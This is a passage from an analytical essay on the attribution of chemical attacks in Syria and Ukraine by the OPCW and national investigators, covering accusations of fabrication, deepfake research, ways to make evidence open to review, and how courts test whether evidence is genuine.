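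Since the fall of Assad in December 2024, the OPCW's published work in Syria has focused on Kafr Zeita, undeclared weapons and 16 further incidents. The 2023 report remains its main account of Douma. New access to the country has so far added more testimony about pressure on witnesses than physical evidence.

Investigators could still do useful work in Douma. If the roofs survive, testing a concrete core from Location 4 would show how strong the concrete was, and therefore whether the cylinder needed to hit it at 50 or 72 metres per second to break through. They could inspect the bedroom floor, where the IIT thinks rubble may have hidden minor damage. They might answer other questions by checking Dumayr's flight log for 7 April and the file from Syria's own investigation, interviewing the occupants of the locked flat and, if the families agree, examining the graves.

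### If the same evidence appeared today

Generative models played no part in the Douma dispute, most of which has little to do with fabricated files. The table separates disputes over whether evidence is genuine, what follows from it, and what the OPCW should have revealed.

| Point in dispute | Kind of dispute | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the cylinders made the holes | Inference; disclosure of the experts' reports | About as hard, if inspectors can measure the site |
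| How a cylinder reached the bed | Inference, and authenticity of the scene | Harder, because it depends on early photographs |
| Source of the chlorinated compounds | Inference; disclosure of concentrations | No harder |
| Frost on the cylinder | Inference from a video | Much harder |
| Cause of the deaths | Inference, from videos and testimony | Much harder |
| Hospital scene | Authenticity | Harder |
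| Toxicologists' opinion and early drafts | Disclosure | Harder, if the leaked files could be forgeries |

The frost would lose the most value as evidence if footage could be synthesized. A forger who had read the IIT's report would now know what colour to show, as with the red-brown valve at Kafr Zeita, so investigators would need the original phone or independent recordings. The same is true of the photographs that show the Location 4 cylinder clean on 9 April and corroded on 25 April, although inspectors took the later one.

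Proving the deaths would be a bigger problem. In 2018, critics who doubted that chlorine had killed the people at Location 2 still had to explain the real bodies on film. Today they could claim that the footage was synthetic and there had been no bodies. Without autopsies or access to the graves, the OPCW could answer only with names and the accounts of relatives and witnesses. Inspectors who reached such a scene today should first try to secure samples from the dead. The chemical evidence would hold up much better, because the FFM itself took most of the samples tested.

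Leaked documents would also be easier to dispute. In 2019 nobody seriously doubted that Henderson's assessment was real, and the OPCW's inquiry confirmed that it was. A language model can now write a convincing email from a dissenting inspector, or the minutes of a meeting that never took place. A government could use such forgeries to discredit a sound investigation, and an organisation that had suppressed real dissent could dismiss genuine leaks as synthetic. If the OPCW had published the toxicologists' opinion in 2019 with its reasons for doubting it, nobody would have needed to leak the minutes.

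## Accusations of fabrication

A government accused of a chemical attack can weaken the finding by alleging that its accusers fabricated the evidence, without forging any itself. In April 2017, about a week after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, Bashar al-Assad told the news agency AFP that he was "100 percent" sure the story was a fabrication, and questioned whether the children in the videos were dead. By then members of the FFM had attended three autopsies in Turkey and watched hospital staff draw survivors' blood, but the mission did not report its conclusions until the end of June.

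The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, who coined the term "liar's dividend", expected the dividend to grow as the public learned how well software can fake a recording. Assad alleged fabrication without mentioning software, and Russian and Syrian officials have mostly relied on older methods.

### Warnings of staged attacks

On 13 March 2018 the chief of the Russian General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, said that fighters in eastern Ghouta were preparing a fake chemical attack to give the United States a pretext for strikes. The attack on Douma came 25 days later. People who believe that the attack was staged treat the warning as proof that Russia knew of the plan, but a government that expected its ally to use chlorine would also have reason to give its explanation in advance.

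Such warnings are also frequent. In September 2018 the Russian defence ministry announced that crews had begun filming a fake attack in Jisr al-Shughur, in Idlib province, and would send the film to television channels that day. No such film became public. In July 2026 the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that Russia's envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, had said Kyiv was ready to stage chemical provocations "under a false flag" to distract from its losses. If a government issues such warnings every few weeks, any attack will come soon after one of them.

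A specific warning would be much more useful than a general one. In December 2012 Syria told the UN that rebels might use chemical weapons, and pointed to a chlorine factory near Aleppo that they had captured. The capture was real, so investigators had good reason to consider stolen chlorine in later cases. A government with intelligence about a planned staging could also give the OPCW a sealed statement naming the place, the chemical and the people involved. If the details matched a later incident, the statement would be strong evidence, and if nothing happened, the failed prediction would be on record.

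### Rejecting a report before it appears

Russia vetoed an extension of the JIM's mandate on 24 October 2017, two days before the JIM delivered its report on Khan Shaykhun. Russia said it wanted to read the report before voting on renewal, which was a fair request. After reading it, Russia vetoed two more resolutions in November.

Russia has also responded to reports on Ukraine before they were published. FDD (2024), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, cites a Russian letter to the OPCW of 12 November 2024, which claimed that the OPCW's investigation had confirmed only that Ukraine had used riot control agents against Russia. The OPCW published the report six days later. On 8 October 2026, 40 days before Ukraine's detailed report came out, Tarabrin rejected all the accusations made at an OPCW meeting, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru.

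If a government would have denied the accusation whatever the report contained, its denial is not evidence that the report is wrong (the likelihood ratio is 1). It is not evidence of guilt either, because an innocent government would deny the accusation just as quickly.

### Explanations that cannot all be true

Russia and Syria gave three accounts of the Khan Shaykhun attack, at most one of which can be true. The day after the attack, the Russian defence ministry said that Syrian aircraft had hit a rebel warehouse and accidentally released the toxic chemicals stored there. Assad then suggested that the film of the attack might have been staged, with no real victims. Russian officials later argued that somebody had deliberately set off a sarin charge on the ground.

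The JIM tested the warehouse and ground-explosion accounts, but evidence against one account does not weaken the others, and a casual reader may remember only that there were several possibilities. After the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury in March 2018, Gordon Ramsay and Sam Robertshaw of King's College London counted 138 separate narratives in 735 articles published over four weeks by the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik.

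An accused government may not know at first what happened and, like investigators, may consider several scenarios. But the probabilities of incompatible explanations cannot add up to more than 100%. An official who is 90% sure that a bomb hit a warehouse can be at most 10% sure that the victims were actors. Investigators can therefore ask a government which explanation it now thinks most likely and which it has dropped.

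### The BZ claim after Salisbury

Sergei Lavrov made a more specific accusation on 14 April 2018, when he claimed that the Skripals had been poisoned with BZ and cited the Spiez laboratory and a set of samples. Four days later Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's Director-General, replied in the Executive Council that the control sample contained 3Q, a precursor of BZ, and that both designated laboratories had reported it.

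The OPCW could refute Lavrov quickly because it knew what it had put into the control sample. If only one laboratory had analysed the samples, or if nobody had recorded the contents of the control, the argument might have gone on for years. The public still had to trust Üzümcü's account, since the full report was confidential. The OPCW could prevent a similar dispute by stating in every public summary that the laboratories received control samples, and by publishing their contents once the analysis is complete.

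Britain had also overstated its evidence. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, implied that scientists at Porton Down had told him the nerve agent came from Russia. On 3 April the laboratory's chief executive said its scientists had identified the agent but not where it was made. Britain's case against Russia also rested on other intelligence, but Johnson's remark made it easier for Moscow to present the whole case as invented.

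### Ukraine's report on the grenade near Illinka

CS, a tear gas, is legal for police use, but the Chemical Weapons Convention bans riot control agents such as CS as a method of warfare. According to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026), Ukrainian investigators concluded that on 20 September 2024 a Mavic 3 drone dropped a Russian-made RG-Vo grenade containing CS on Zemlya, a border guards' observation post near the village of Illinka in the Dnipropetrovsk region.

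Ukraine asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit. OPCW (2024) describes the material as samples already in Ukraine's custody, with documents and evidence about their collection. The OPCW team received digital files, testimony, a grenade shell and two soil samples, and designated laboratories confirmed CS. OPCW (2025), on a second visit, reports that two laboratories working separately found CS or related compounds in grenades, soil and vegetation from the front line. In June 2025, after a later incident, the OPCW judged that Ukrainian experts' procedures were, overall, in line with the standards it follows. It also checked the metadata of the photographs and videos it received and considered the files authentic.

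None of these reports named an attacker. The OPCW Secretariat's mandate was to establish whether Ukrainians had really found the grenades along the front. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* quotes the Secretariat's explanation that this mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from".

Ukraine then ran its own investigation of the Illinka attack, with OPCW help. The 2018 decision that led to the IIT also lets a state request such help, and Ukraine was the first to do so, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua. On 17 November 2026 the Secretariat circulated the national report to all 193 member states at Ukraine's request. The 79-page report blames Russian forces. Investigators examined the grenade's production and supply, and a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel showing a tear gas grenade falling on Ukrainian troops, according to Meduza's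 *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). Two days later Ukrainian prosecutors named a Russian regimental commander as a suspect. They allege that he ordered attacks in which his troops dropped at least seven CS grenades in the area between September 2024 and January 2025.

The Secretariat found Ukraine's handling of samples, digital evidence and custody consistent with its own standards. This is useful independent support for the procedures, but not for the conclusion. It does not show that the Telegram video is genuine, and the OPCW's 2025 metadata check concerned other files.

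Officials from 34 countries and the European Union welcomed the report on 25 November and called for an end to the use of riot control agents in the war. They also demanded that the next steps include identifying perpetrators "through the mechanisms of the OPCW" (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*), which suggests they did not think the national report settled the matter.

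Tarabrin rejected it, claiming that the report rests on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Ukraine’s own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti quotes his speech to the Conference on 26 November, in which he said that Ukraine's backers demanded blind faith in "mythical" figures of more than 14,000 confirmed cases.

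He has a point about the figures. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 uses of munitions with riot control agents or toxic chemicals since 2022, but the OPCW has examined only a handful of incidents. Some news stories blur the difference by saying the national report documented all 14,000 cases. Inspectors could check the total by examining a random sample. If they examined 60 cases and the records supported every one, they could be about 95% sure that fewer than 5% of all the cases were unsupported.

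### How to test the Telegram post

"Fabricated" could mean several things here, and a different kind of evidence would answer each.

| What the claim could mean | What would test it |
|---|---|
| The post never existed, and somebody invented a screenshot or an export | Copies in web archives, forwards in unrelated channels, subscribers' phones |
| The post existed, but Ukrainians ran the channel | The channel's earlier posts and contacts, and Telegram's own account records |
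| A pro-Russian channel posted the video, but it shows another place or day | A match with the trench and with where the guards found the shell |
| A generative model produced the video | A copy that an outsider saved in autumn 2024; the original file from the drone's controller |
| Ukrainians filmed themselves dropping the grenade | Flight data, radio intercepts, separate interviews with the guards |

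The channel's disappearance is weak evidence either way. Owners delete channels for many reasons, and a soldier who had posted evidence of a banned attack would have good reason to do so. A forger might also prefer a deleted channel, because nobody can look through it. Telegram numbers the posts in a channel in sequence, and forwarded posts normally carry the name of the channel they came from. If several unrelated channels forwarded the video in September 2024, the post was not invented for a report in 2026. If nobody outside the Ukrainian investigation has any trace of the post, Tarabrin's claim deserves more weight, although small channels often leave few traces.

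Ukraine could settle much of this by publishing the channel's name and identification number, the post number, the date investigators saved the post and the hash of the saved file. Russia could help by saying why it considers the post false. For example, if its experts know that the channel had closed before 20 September 2024, they should be able to show when it closed.

A dated copy from autumn 2024 would also make AI generation unlikely, since the video models of the time could hardly have reproduced a particular trench. The video could still have been staged or wrongly captioned.

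The post matters most to the last step of the finding, which attributes the grenade to Russian troops. The grenade shell and the soil contained CS no matter who ran the Telegram channel, but they don't establish who used the grenade. Ukrainians collected them, both sides fly that commercial drone model, and Ukrainian troops could have picked up an unused Russian grenade. A video from the Russian side is valuable because its owner had no reason to incriminate Russian troops, but it loses that value if Ukrainians ran the channel.

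Other Russian sources support the broader allegation. In a 2024 statement to the OPCW's Executive Council, published on the OPCW's website, Britain said that a Russia Today reporter, Andrey Filatov, had presented footage of Russian forces dropping a "gas grenade" on Ukrainians. This makes an attack like the one at Illinka more plausible to begin with, but it does not show who flew the drone on 20 September. Together, the post, the supply records and the pattern make Russian responsibility seem likely, though the case would be weaker if the post turned out to be false.

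### Experiments on the liar's dividend

*The Liar's Dividend*, by the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno in the *American Political Science Review*, reports the largest test of such accusations. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read reports of real scandals involving politicians, followed by an invented response. In some versions the politician said that nobody could know what was true any more. In others the politician tried to rally supporters by attacking opponents for spreading lies. Both responses raised support for the politician more than silence or an apology did.

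The effect held for written reports of a scandal but largely disappeared when participants saw video of it. Footage may therefore help investigators, but most people learn of an attribution from a written news story. The experiments also predate the first convincing video models, and viewers who know that anyone can generate a clip may now doubt video as readily as text. In the study by Liang and colleagues, reviewers called genuine crisis footage "generated" in more than a fifth of their judgments, without any politician prompting them.

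Other experiments show that deepfakes, and warnings about them, can increase general doubt. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. Few believed it, but more than a third of those who saw a version that didn't reveal the deception were unsure, compared with just over a quarter of those who saw a version that explained it. The unsure viewers trusted news on social media less. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that warning people about deepfakes made them disbelieve real political videos but didn't help them spot fake ones. An official may therefore benefit from talking about deepfakes in general, without disputing a particular recording.

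However, in more recent experiments by the psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, many participants who had been told that a video of a confession was a deepfake still relied on it when they judged the person's guilt. This is bad for victims of fakes, but it also suggests that falsely calling a genuine video fake has a limited effect.

None of these studies tested a government denying a war crime to foreign readers. Audiences already have views about Russia or Ukraine, and diplomats vote as their governments instruct. The studies support the modest conclusion that a denial has little downside and can persuade some people, especially those who have read about the evidence but not seen it.

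### Accusations that deserved a hearing

In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of attacking people in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan with fungal toxins, known as "yellow rain". The evidence included refugees' accounts, leaves with yellow spots and a few positive laboratory tests. Other laboratories, including Porton Down, could not confirm the toxins. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that the spots were mostly pollen in bee droppings. Critics of the laboratory work proved they were right by examining more samples.

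Western governments have also alleged staging. Syria and Russia blamed rebels for a chlorine attack on Aleppo in November 2018, while Washington said that government forces had probably used tear gas and fabricated the chlorine claim. In 2020 the FFM reported that it could not establish whether anyone had used a chemical as a weapon there.

In May 2024 the OPCW called both Russia's and Ukraine's accusations "insufficiently substantiated", as The Kyiv Independent's *Watchdog* reported. Ukraine then supplied samples that designated laboratories could test. Russia has made many accusations. Britain counted more than 20 Russian diplomatic notes about Ukraine in 2022 alone and said none contained evidence, according to the United Kingdom's *Addressing the threat from chemical weapons use* (2022). Some later claims are more specific. The Russian Federation's *Preparation for the use of toxic chemicals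 by special services of Ukraine* (2025) describes improvised explosive devices with test tubes of liquid, found in Ilyinka, a village in the Donetsk region (not the Illinka of the tear gas report). In July 2026 Tarabrin said Ukrainian forces had used munitions with the choking agent chloropicrin on 6 January and 17 April, according to the Russian state broadcaster's site Vesti.

Russia also asked the OPCW in 2025 to send experts. It is entitled to the same treatment as Ukraine, with analysis by two designated laboratories, a chain-of-custody check and a published result. Refusing to test Russia's claims because many earlier ones were unsupported would repeat the mistake of judging evidence by who supplied it.

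### Telling a testable objection from an empty one

A useful objection specifies which item is supposedly false and how. It also implies that something would look different if the objection were wrong. The following examples vary considerably in how well they meet these criteria.

| Objection | What could refute it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Spiez found BZ in samples from Salisbury | Records of what was in the control sample | Refuted in four days |
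| The Illinka report relies on a fabricated post | A dated copy held by an outsider | Open |
| The 14,000 Ukrainian cases are "mythical" | A check of randomly chosen cases | Open |
| The OPCW experts who handled Ukraine's samples may not be honest | Nothing, unless Russia names specific errors | Not testable as stated |
| Kyiv is ready to stage an attack | Nothing, since it gives no date or place | Not testable |

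Tarabrin made the fourth objection in September 2026, when, according to Vesti, he said the OPCW's report on Ukraine was full of inconsistencies and manipulation. He could make the objection testable by listing the inconsistencies and manipulation he alleges. If he doubts the chemistry, Russia could ask for a reserve portion of a sample to be tested by one of its own two designated laboratories and by a laboratory that Ukraine accepts, with control samples that neither can recognise.

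A critic who can test a claim but declines to is in a weaker position than one who has no access to the evidence. Syria held the Douma cylinders for three years, so its failure to have them examined counted against its account. Russia does not hold the grenade shell from Illinka and may not hold the post either, so its failure to provide proof counts for less. Critics should get access to the evidence before facing a reasonable deadline for objections.

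Investigators also need a rule for when to stop answering objections. A critic can raise a new objection each time one is refuted, and an organisation with a few dozen specialists cannot investigate them all. It could reply in full when a critic identifies a specific item of evidence and an alleged defect in it, and otherwise ask once, in writing, for the missing details. If it published these requests and any replies with the report, readers could see which accusations critics were prepared to support.

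## Outside review and use in court

The IIT treats almost everything it receives from outside sources as highly confidential. Witnesses need this protection because a neighbour could recognise a man who says he stood at the mouth of a particular cave at 19:20, even without his name. But confidentiality also prevents critics from identifying specific flaws in the evidence and independent experts from repeating the analysis, although states may impose penalties based on that analysis.

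### What outsiders can check

The Kafr Zeita report is long and fairly open for a document of its kind. The table shows what an outside expert could and could not examine.

| Step in the finding | What the OPCW published | What it kept back |
|---|---|---|
| The cylinder released chlorine | Chloride and copper measurements, and the place each sample came from | Names of the laboratories, raw instrument data, the full method for detecting DCOA |
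| It hit the ground at 120 metres per second | The result and an image of the simulated dent | The simulation files, the properties of the steel and soil, the results of any drop trials |
| An aircraft dropped it | Graphs of impact speed and angle for different heights | The code |
| The helicopter came from Hama | The list of airbases and the dates of the satellite images | The spotters' statements, the pilots' analysis, Hama's flight records |
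| The Tiger Forces controlled it | The conclusion | The documents and the witness statement behind it |

An engineer can recompute the drop heights independently, and a chemist can judge whether the measurements support the conclusion about chlorine. Neither can test the last two steps, which are the weakest.

Even a small inconsistency is hard to resolve from outside. OPCW credits the figure of 120 metres per second to its terminal ballistics expert and says it consulted this expert and the trajectory expert independently. However, according to a footnote, the simulations behind the figure are in the trajectory expert's report. This may be a slip, but the two opinions would carry less weight if one expert had done both calculations.

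Some of the redactions have little to do with protecting witnesses. The OPCW blacked out the name of Syria's former president, which is public knowledge, and links to news reports about the generals' meeting near the front. Withholding officers' names is defensible, because the IIT cannot decide whether an individual is guilty. Hiding links to published articles only makes it harder for readers to check those sources. Every member state, including Russia, can read the redacted paragraphs and the names in them, but the victims in Kafr Zeita cannot.

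### Proposals for review, disclosure and testing

People involved in these disputes have made two demands. In 2021 the Berlin Group 21 asked the OPCW to hear everyone who had worked on the Douma investigation. That would have taken few resources and might have shown earlier which objections had answers, but it would not have brought in new experts. *Syria's chemical weapons victims* (Ali, 2026) reports that Abdulghany has since asked for evidence to be preserved, and its chain of custody documented, before anyone destroys material from Syria's weapons programme. This would delay some destruction but protect the samples on which future trials may depend.

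The other measures discussed here are inferences from practice in other fields and from the gaps in the Kafr Zeita report.

**Publishing simulation inputs and code.** The Dutch Safety Board set a good precedent in 2015, when it published its contractors' damage and blast studies as appendices to its report on flight MH17, the airliner shot down over Ukraine. The Russian missile manufacturer Almaz-Antey still disputed the type of missile and the launch area, but the dispute was then about identifiable fragments and angles. To do the same, the OPCW would need contracts that allow publication and perhaps a few weeks of its experts' time to document the files. Others could then vary the wall thickness, the hardness of the ground or the amount of chlorine in the cylinder, and see how much the estimated speed changed. They could not tell from the code whether the cylinder had really landed where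 the photographs show it.

The OPCW could let a panel of security-cleared experts read the full file behind a finding. British courts do something similar in some immigration and terrorism cases, where security-cleared lawyers called special advocates see secret evidence and argue for the person who is not allowed to see it. The OPCW panel might have four members, at least one nominated by a state that doubts the finding. They would read the file on OPCW premises, with codes in place of witnesses' names, and publish a list of the steps they could and could not reproduce.

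This is the only measure here that would open the last two rows of the table to outsiders, but it is also the riskiest. An expert nominated by a government might report to its intelligence service, and the Douma leaks show that confidentiality rules are sometimes broken. Witnesses would have to consent, and some would refuse. A weakness of the British system would also carry over. After seeing the secret evidence, special advocates generally cannot discuss it with the person they represent, who may be the only one able to explain it.

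**The OPCW could appoint a second team to argue the opposing case.** After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to challenge its own prevailing assessments. An OPCW team would need two or three analysts for a few months, with full access and the right to publish a dissent. At Kafr Zeita, it could have asked why 14 witnesses reported seeing the cloud in sunlight after sunset, or why the comparison of brass colours covers only two dates. Anyone can find these problems in the public version of the report, so the OPCW could have dealt with them before publication.

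Real sceptics may be more useful than people assigned to play the part. In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, groups thought of more and better solutions when a member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. The OPCW should therefore recruit people who doubt the finding, provided they accept the rules on evidence.

Publishing a hash of each file on receipt costs almost nothing, but a list of plain hashes could endanger witnesses. A security service that already has a copy of a video could calculate its hash, find it on the list and conclude that the person who filmed it had talked to the OPCW. The OPCW can prevent this by adding a secret random string to each file before hashing it.

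The OPCW can also combine the hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until a single hash represents the whole day's intake, and publish only that hash. Nobody, including OPCW staff, could then add a file and backdate it. To prove later that a file belonged to the batch, the OPCW would reveal the file, its random string and a short list of other hashes. Even if all 15,600 files in the Kafr Zeita case had arrived on one day, the list would contain only 14 hashes.

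**Planting synthetic items in exercises.** The OPCW already tests its laboratories with samples whose contents it knows, but it has published no comparable test of the people who judge videos, statements and documents. Its working group on AI suggested training with simulated social media, the closest idea from inside the organisation. Airport security goes further, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices.

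In an OPCW exercise, organisers would mix fabricated items with genuine ones in an invented case file, then count the fakes investigators miss and the genuine items they reject. The sample must be reasonably large, because even a team that catches all 30 planted fakes could have a true miss rate of almost 10%. If it catches 24, its true detection rate probably lies between about 61% and 92%. The organisers would need several weeks to make 30 good forgeries with plausible custody records, and they must keep the forgeries out of real case files, which may go to a court.

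An accused government would quote a bad score, but without any score the OPCW can't say how much a finding of no forgeries means. Of the five measures, hashing and the simulation files should come first, because they are cheap and endanger nobody. The OPCW would learn the most about synthetic evidence from the exercises.

### From attribution to criminal proof

The IIT must pass its information to the IIIM, which helps prosecutors on request. In March 2026 the International Partnership against Impunity for the Use of Chemical Weapons (2026), a group of 40 states and the European Union, noted that court proceedings over chemical weapons were under way in several of its members. The group promised to cooperate with criminal investigations as far as possible.

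A court that receives the IIT's evidence applies a stricter test. Criminal procedure usually has several thresholds of proof, and the IIT's standard resembles the lowest.

| Stage | International Criminal Court | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest or formal charge | Reasonable grounds to believe | Serious or consistent indications | Strong suspicion |
| Sending the case to trial | Substantial grounds to believe | Sufficient charges | Conviction is likely |
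| Conviction | Beyond reasonable doubt | The court's inner conviction | The judges' full conviction |

For arrest warrants, the International Criminal Court (ICC) uses a standard of proof with the same wording as the IIT's. Evidence that leaves investigators only about 70% sure of the whole finding could meet that standard, but no court should convict on it.

A prosecutor must also prove what one person did and knew. The IIT found that a helicopter under the Tiger Forces' control dropped the cylinder. It obtained no information pointing to a rogue unit, but it could not establish who gave the order. The IIT understands that the chief of Air Force Intelligence passed commanders' requests for chemical weapons to the units that delivered and loaded them, and that the commander of Hama Airbase kept the helicopters fuelled and airworthy. Either man might be a defendant, but the base commander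 did not necessarily know what the helicopters carried that evening.

Defendants can also challenge witnesses, unlike the governments named in an IIT report. The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind France and Germany, is wary of convictions that depend mainly on witnesses the defence could not question. An anonymous statement that helped the IIT may therefore carry little weight at trial unless the person agrees to testify. The IIIM can ask them to, but a witness who spoke confidentially in 2016 may refuse.

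### The French and German cases

The French investigation into the Ghouta attack of August 2013 has gone furthest. Judges issued an arrest warrant for Bashar al-Assad in November 2023. EJIL: Talk!'s *Twelve Years On* (2023) describes the warrant alongside possible chemical weapons prosecutions in Germany and Sweden. France's highest court annulled the warrant in July 2025 because a serving head of state has immunity from foreign courts. Assad had lost office by then, and investigating judges soon issued a new warrant.

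Bassam al-Hassan, a former major general who headed the security and military office at the presidential palace until Assad fell, is in French custody. Lebanese authorities arrested him north of Beirut in November 2026, and he reached Paris on 2 December, according to Naharnet's *Former Assad aide detained in France over 2013 chemical attack* (2026). A day later, French judges charged him with complicity in crimes against humanity (Euronews' *L'ex-général syrien Bassam al-Hassan mis en examen en France*, 2026) and in war crimes (Israel National News' *France charges former top Assad adviser with war crimes over chemical attacks*, 2026). Being charged in this way (*mis en examen*) means that the judges see serious or consistent indications against him, but they may still drop the case.

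*Could the extradition of a former Assad adviser unlock justice* (Gornall, 2026) considers whether the quick extradition could open the way to prosecuting other officials in exile. It might if the evidence is strong enough, but Ghouta is a difficult case to start with. Neither the JIM nor the IIT attributed that attack, so the French judges have no international finding to build on. They do have good physical evidence, because UN inspectors took samples in Ghouta within days and confirmed sarin.

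It is harder to establish what an official in the palace ordered or knew. Retired Syrian general Mustafa al-Sheikh told the news agency The Media Line, in an article republished by The Jerusalem Post, that a technical match between the munitions found in 2026 and earlier evidence could strengthen prosecutions. But a match would not show who in Damascus gave the order.

The German file began with a criminal complaint about the sarin attacks on Ghouta and Khan Shaykhun. The Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal organisation, prepared it with Syrian partners and published a summary, *Eastern and Western Ghouta Sarin Attack* (2020). The Initiative and its partners interviewed more than 90 witnesses, including many former government insiders who were willing to testify if prosecutors opened a case, according to the Initiative's *German Criminal Investigation into Chemical Weapons Attacks in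 Syria*. The Initiative also represents 17 survivors. Insiders can describe orders, which laboratory tests cannot detect, but some will want to play down their own guilt or secure asylum, so judges need to hear them questioned.

### Preparations for trials in Syria

On 15 July 2026 Syria announced the arrest of a former colonel, Ahmad Habib Ali. *Syria’s Interior Ministry arrests former regime official over sarin weapons program* (Jairoudieh, 2026) identifies him as a former senior official of the Scientific Studies and Research Center. He allegedly managed sarin stocks and supervised production of about 20 chemical bombs that government forces used on Syrian towns in 2013 and 2017, according to Ynet's *Syria arrests ex-Assad chemical weapons chief over 2013 and 2017 sarin attacks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Syria arrests former officer on suspicion of overseeing sarin bomb production*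 lists murder and participation in the use of prohibited weapons among the possible charges.

Abdulghany (2026), in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, argues that prosecutors should bring a chemical weapons charge against a detainee only if they can identify a specific incident and evidence. For Ali, they would have to link bombs he supervised to a specific attack. Production records and fragments from Ltamenah or Khan Shaykhun might establish that link.

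Syrian law is another obstacle. The Penal Code does not define war crimes, crimes against humanity or command responsibility, according to *Fair-trial shortcomings in Syria’s transitional justice process* (2026) by the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre (SJAC). SJAC monitors the trials and helps prosecutors find witnesses, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the prosecution's problems. As of July 2025, Syria had also not adopted the criminal legislation that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. Murder is a safer charge because it was a crime in Syria throughout the war.

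The first trials of Assad-era leaders have not dealt with chemical weapons. In August 2026 the Fourth Criminal Court in Damascus sentenced Assad to death in his absence, but by 19 November it had not published its reasoned judgment (Abdulghany, 2026, *A Verdict with No Public Record*). Outsiders could read the IIT's reasoning about Kafr Zeita, but in Assad's case they had only the oral ruling. SJAC found no evidence about the chain of command behind the verdict. On 16 November the court opened another trial, with 26 defendants. It is trying 24 of them, including Assad, in their absence. The listed charges are murder, torture, enforced disappearance and looting public money (Mohammed, 2026, *الجنايات الرابعة بدمشق تعقد جلسة لمحاكمة متهمين اثنين حضورياً و24 متهماً غيابياً*).

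The death sentences could deprive a Syrian chemical weapons trial of its best evidence. Under its terms of reference, the IIIM may share material only with courts that respect fair-trial standards and would not apply the death penalty to the crimes concerned. Unless Syria rules out execution in these cases, the IIT's samples, measurements and statements may reach a court in Paris but not one in Damascus. Abdulghany complained at an event in May that the evidence exists but the institution able to use it does not (SNHR, *From Documentation to Accountability*, 2026). A Syrian law suspending the death penalty for such crimes would remove one barrier.

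### Who must prove that evidence is genuine

At the ICC the prosecutor must prove guilt, and the court's statute forbids shifting that burden to the accused. A defendant therefore never has to prove that a video is fake, because reasonable doubt about a fact essential to the charge is enough for acquittal. The judges are free to decide how much weight to give evidence. In the case against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, they required proof in 2010 that recordings were original and intact before admitting them. In many later cases they have admitted items first and assessed their authenticity in the final judgment.

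That approach suits evidence that judges can only understand as a whole, but the defence may learn only after a trial of several years that the judges relied on a disputed clip. The ICC's Rules of Procedure and Evidence contain no special test for synthetic media. The practical changes have come earlier in the process. OTPLink, a portal launched in 2023, lets witnesses and organisations send files straight to the prosecutor, which shortens the chain of custody. Knowingly presenting false or forged evidence is an offence under the ICC's statute, and the court can punish it, whereas the IIT has no such power.

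Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item must produce enough evidence for a jury reasonably to find it genuine. This threshold is low. A witness who knows a person's voice can authenticate a recording of it, which is a concern now that software can clone voices. Since December 2017, a qualified person has been able to use a file's hash to certify that it is a true copy, usually without testifying.

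The committee that drafts these rules has considered two changes. The first, Rule 901(c), would cover suspected AI fabrications. A challenger would have to give the judge enough evidence for a jury reasonably to find that the item was fabricated with AI, and the party offering it would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. In 2025 the committee kept this text in reserve, partly because few deepfakes had reached the courts. Instead it published Rule 707 for comment, which would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to evidence that is acknowledged to be machine-generated and offered without an expert. This could include the output of a deepfake detector. Because of the approval process, Rule 707 cannot take effect before December 2027. In Louisiana, lawyers have had to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before offering it since August 2025.

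Under the draft Rule 901(c), a bare allegation of forgery would not trigger the second step. California judge Evette Pennypacker took a similar view in 2023, when Tesla's lawyers suggested that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes. She found the argument troubling because it would let any famous person avoid responsibility for public remarks. She ordered Musk to testify about the statements.

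France and Germany rely more on the judge. A German court must investigate relevant facts on its own initiative. In France, al-Hassan's lawyers can ask the investigating judge for an expert examination of a document or video, and the judge must give reasons for refusing. The request must raise a technical question, but the lawyers don't have to prove forgery.

How much a challenger should have to show depends on the item. If the defence called a Ghouta video synthetic without giving a reason, and an outside archive had held the file since 2013, the judges could reasonably dismiss the objection. If prosecutors offered a scanned order that first appeared in 2026, with no original and no register entry, they should have to prove its origin even if no one had challenged it.
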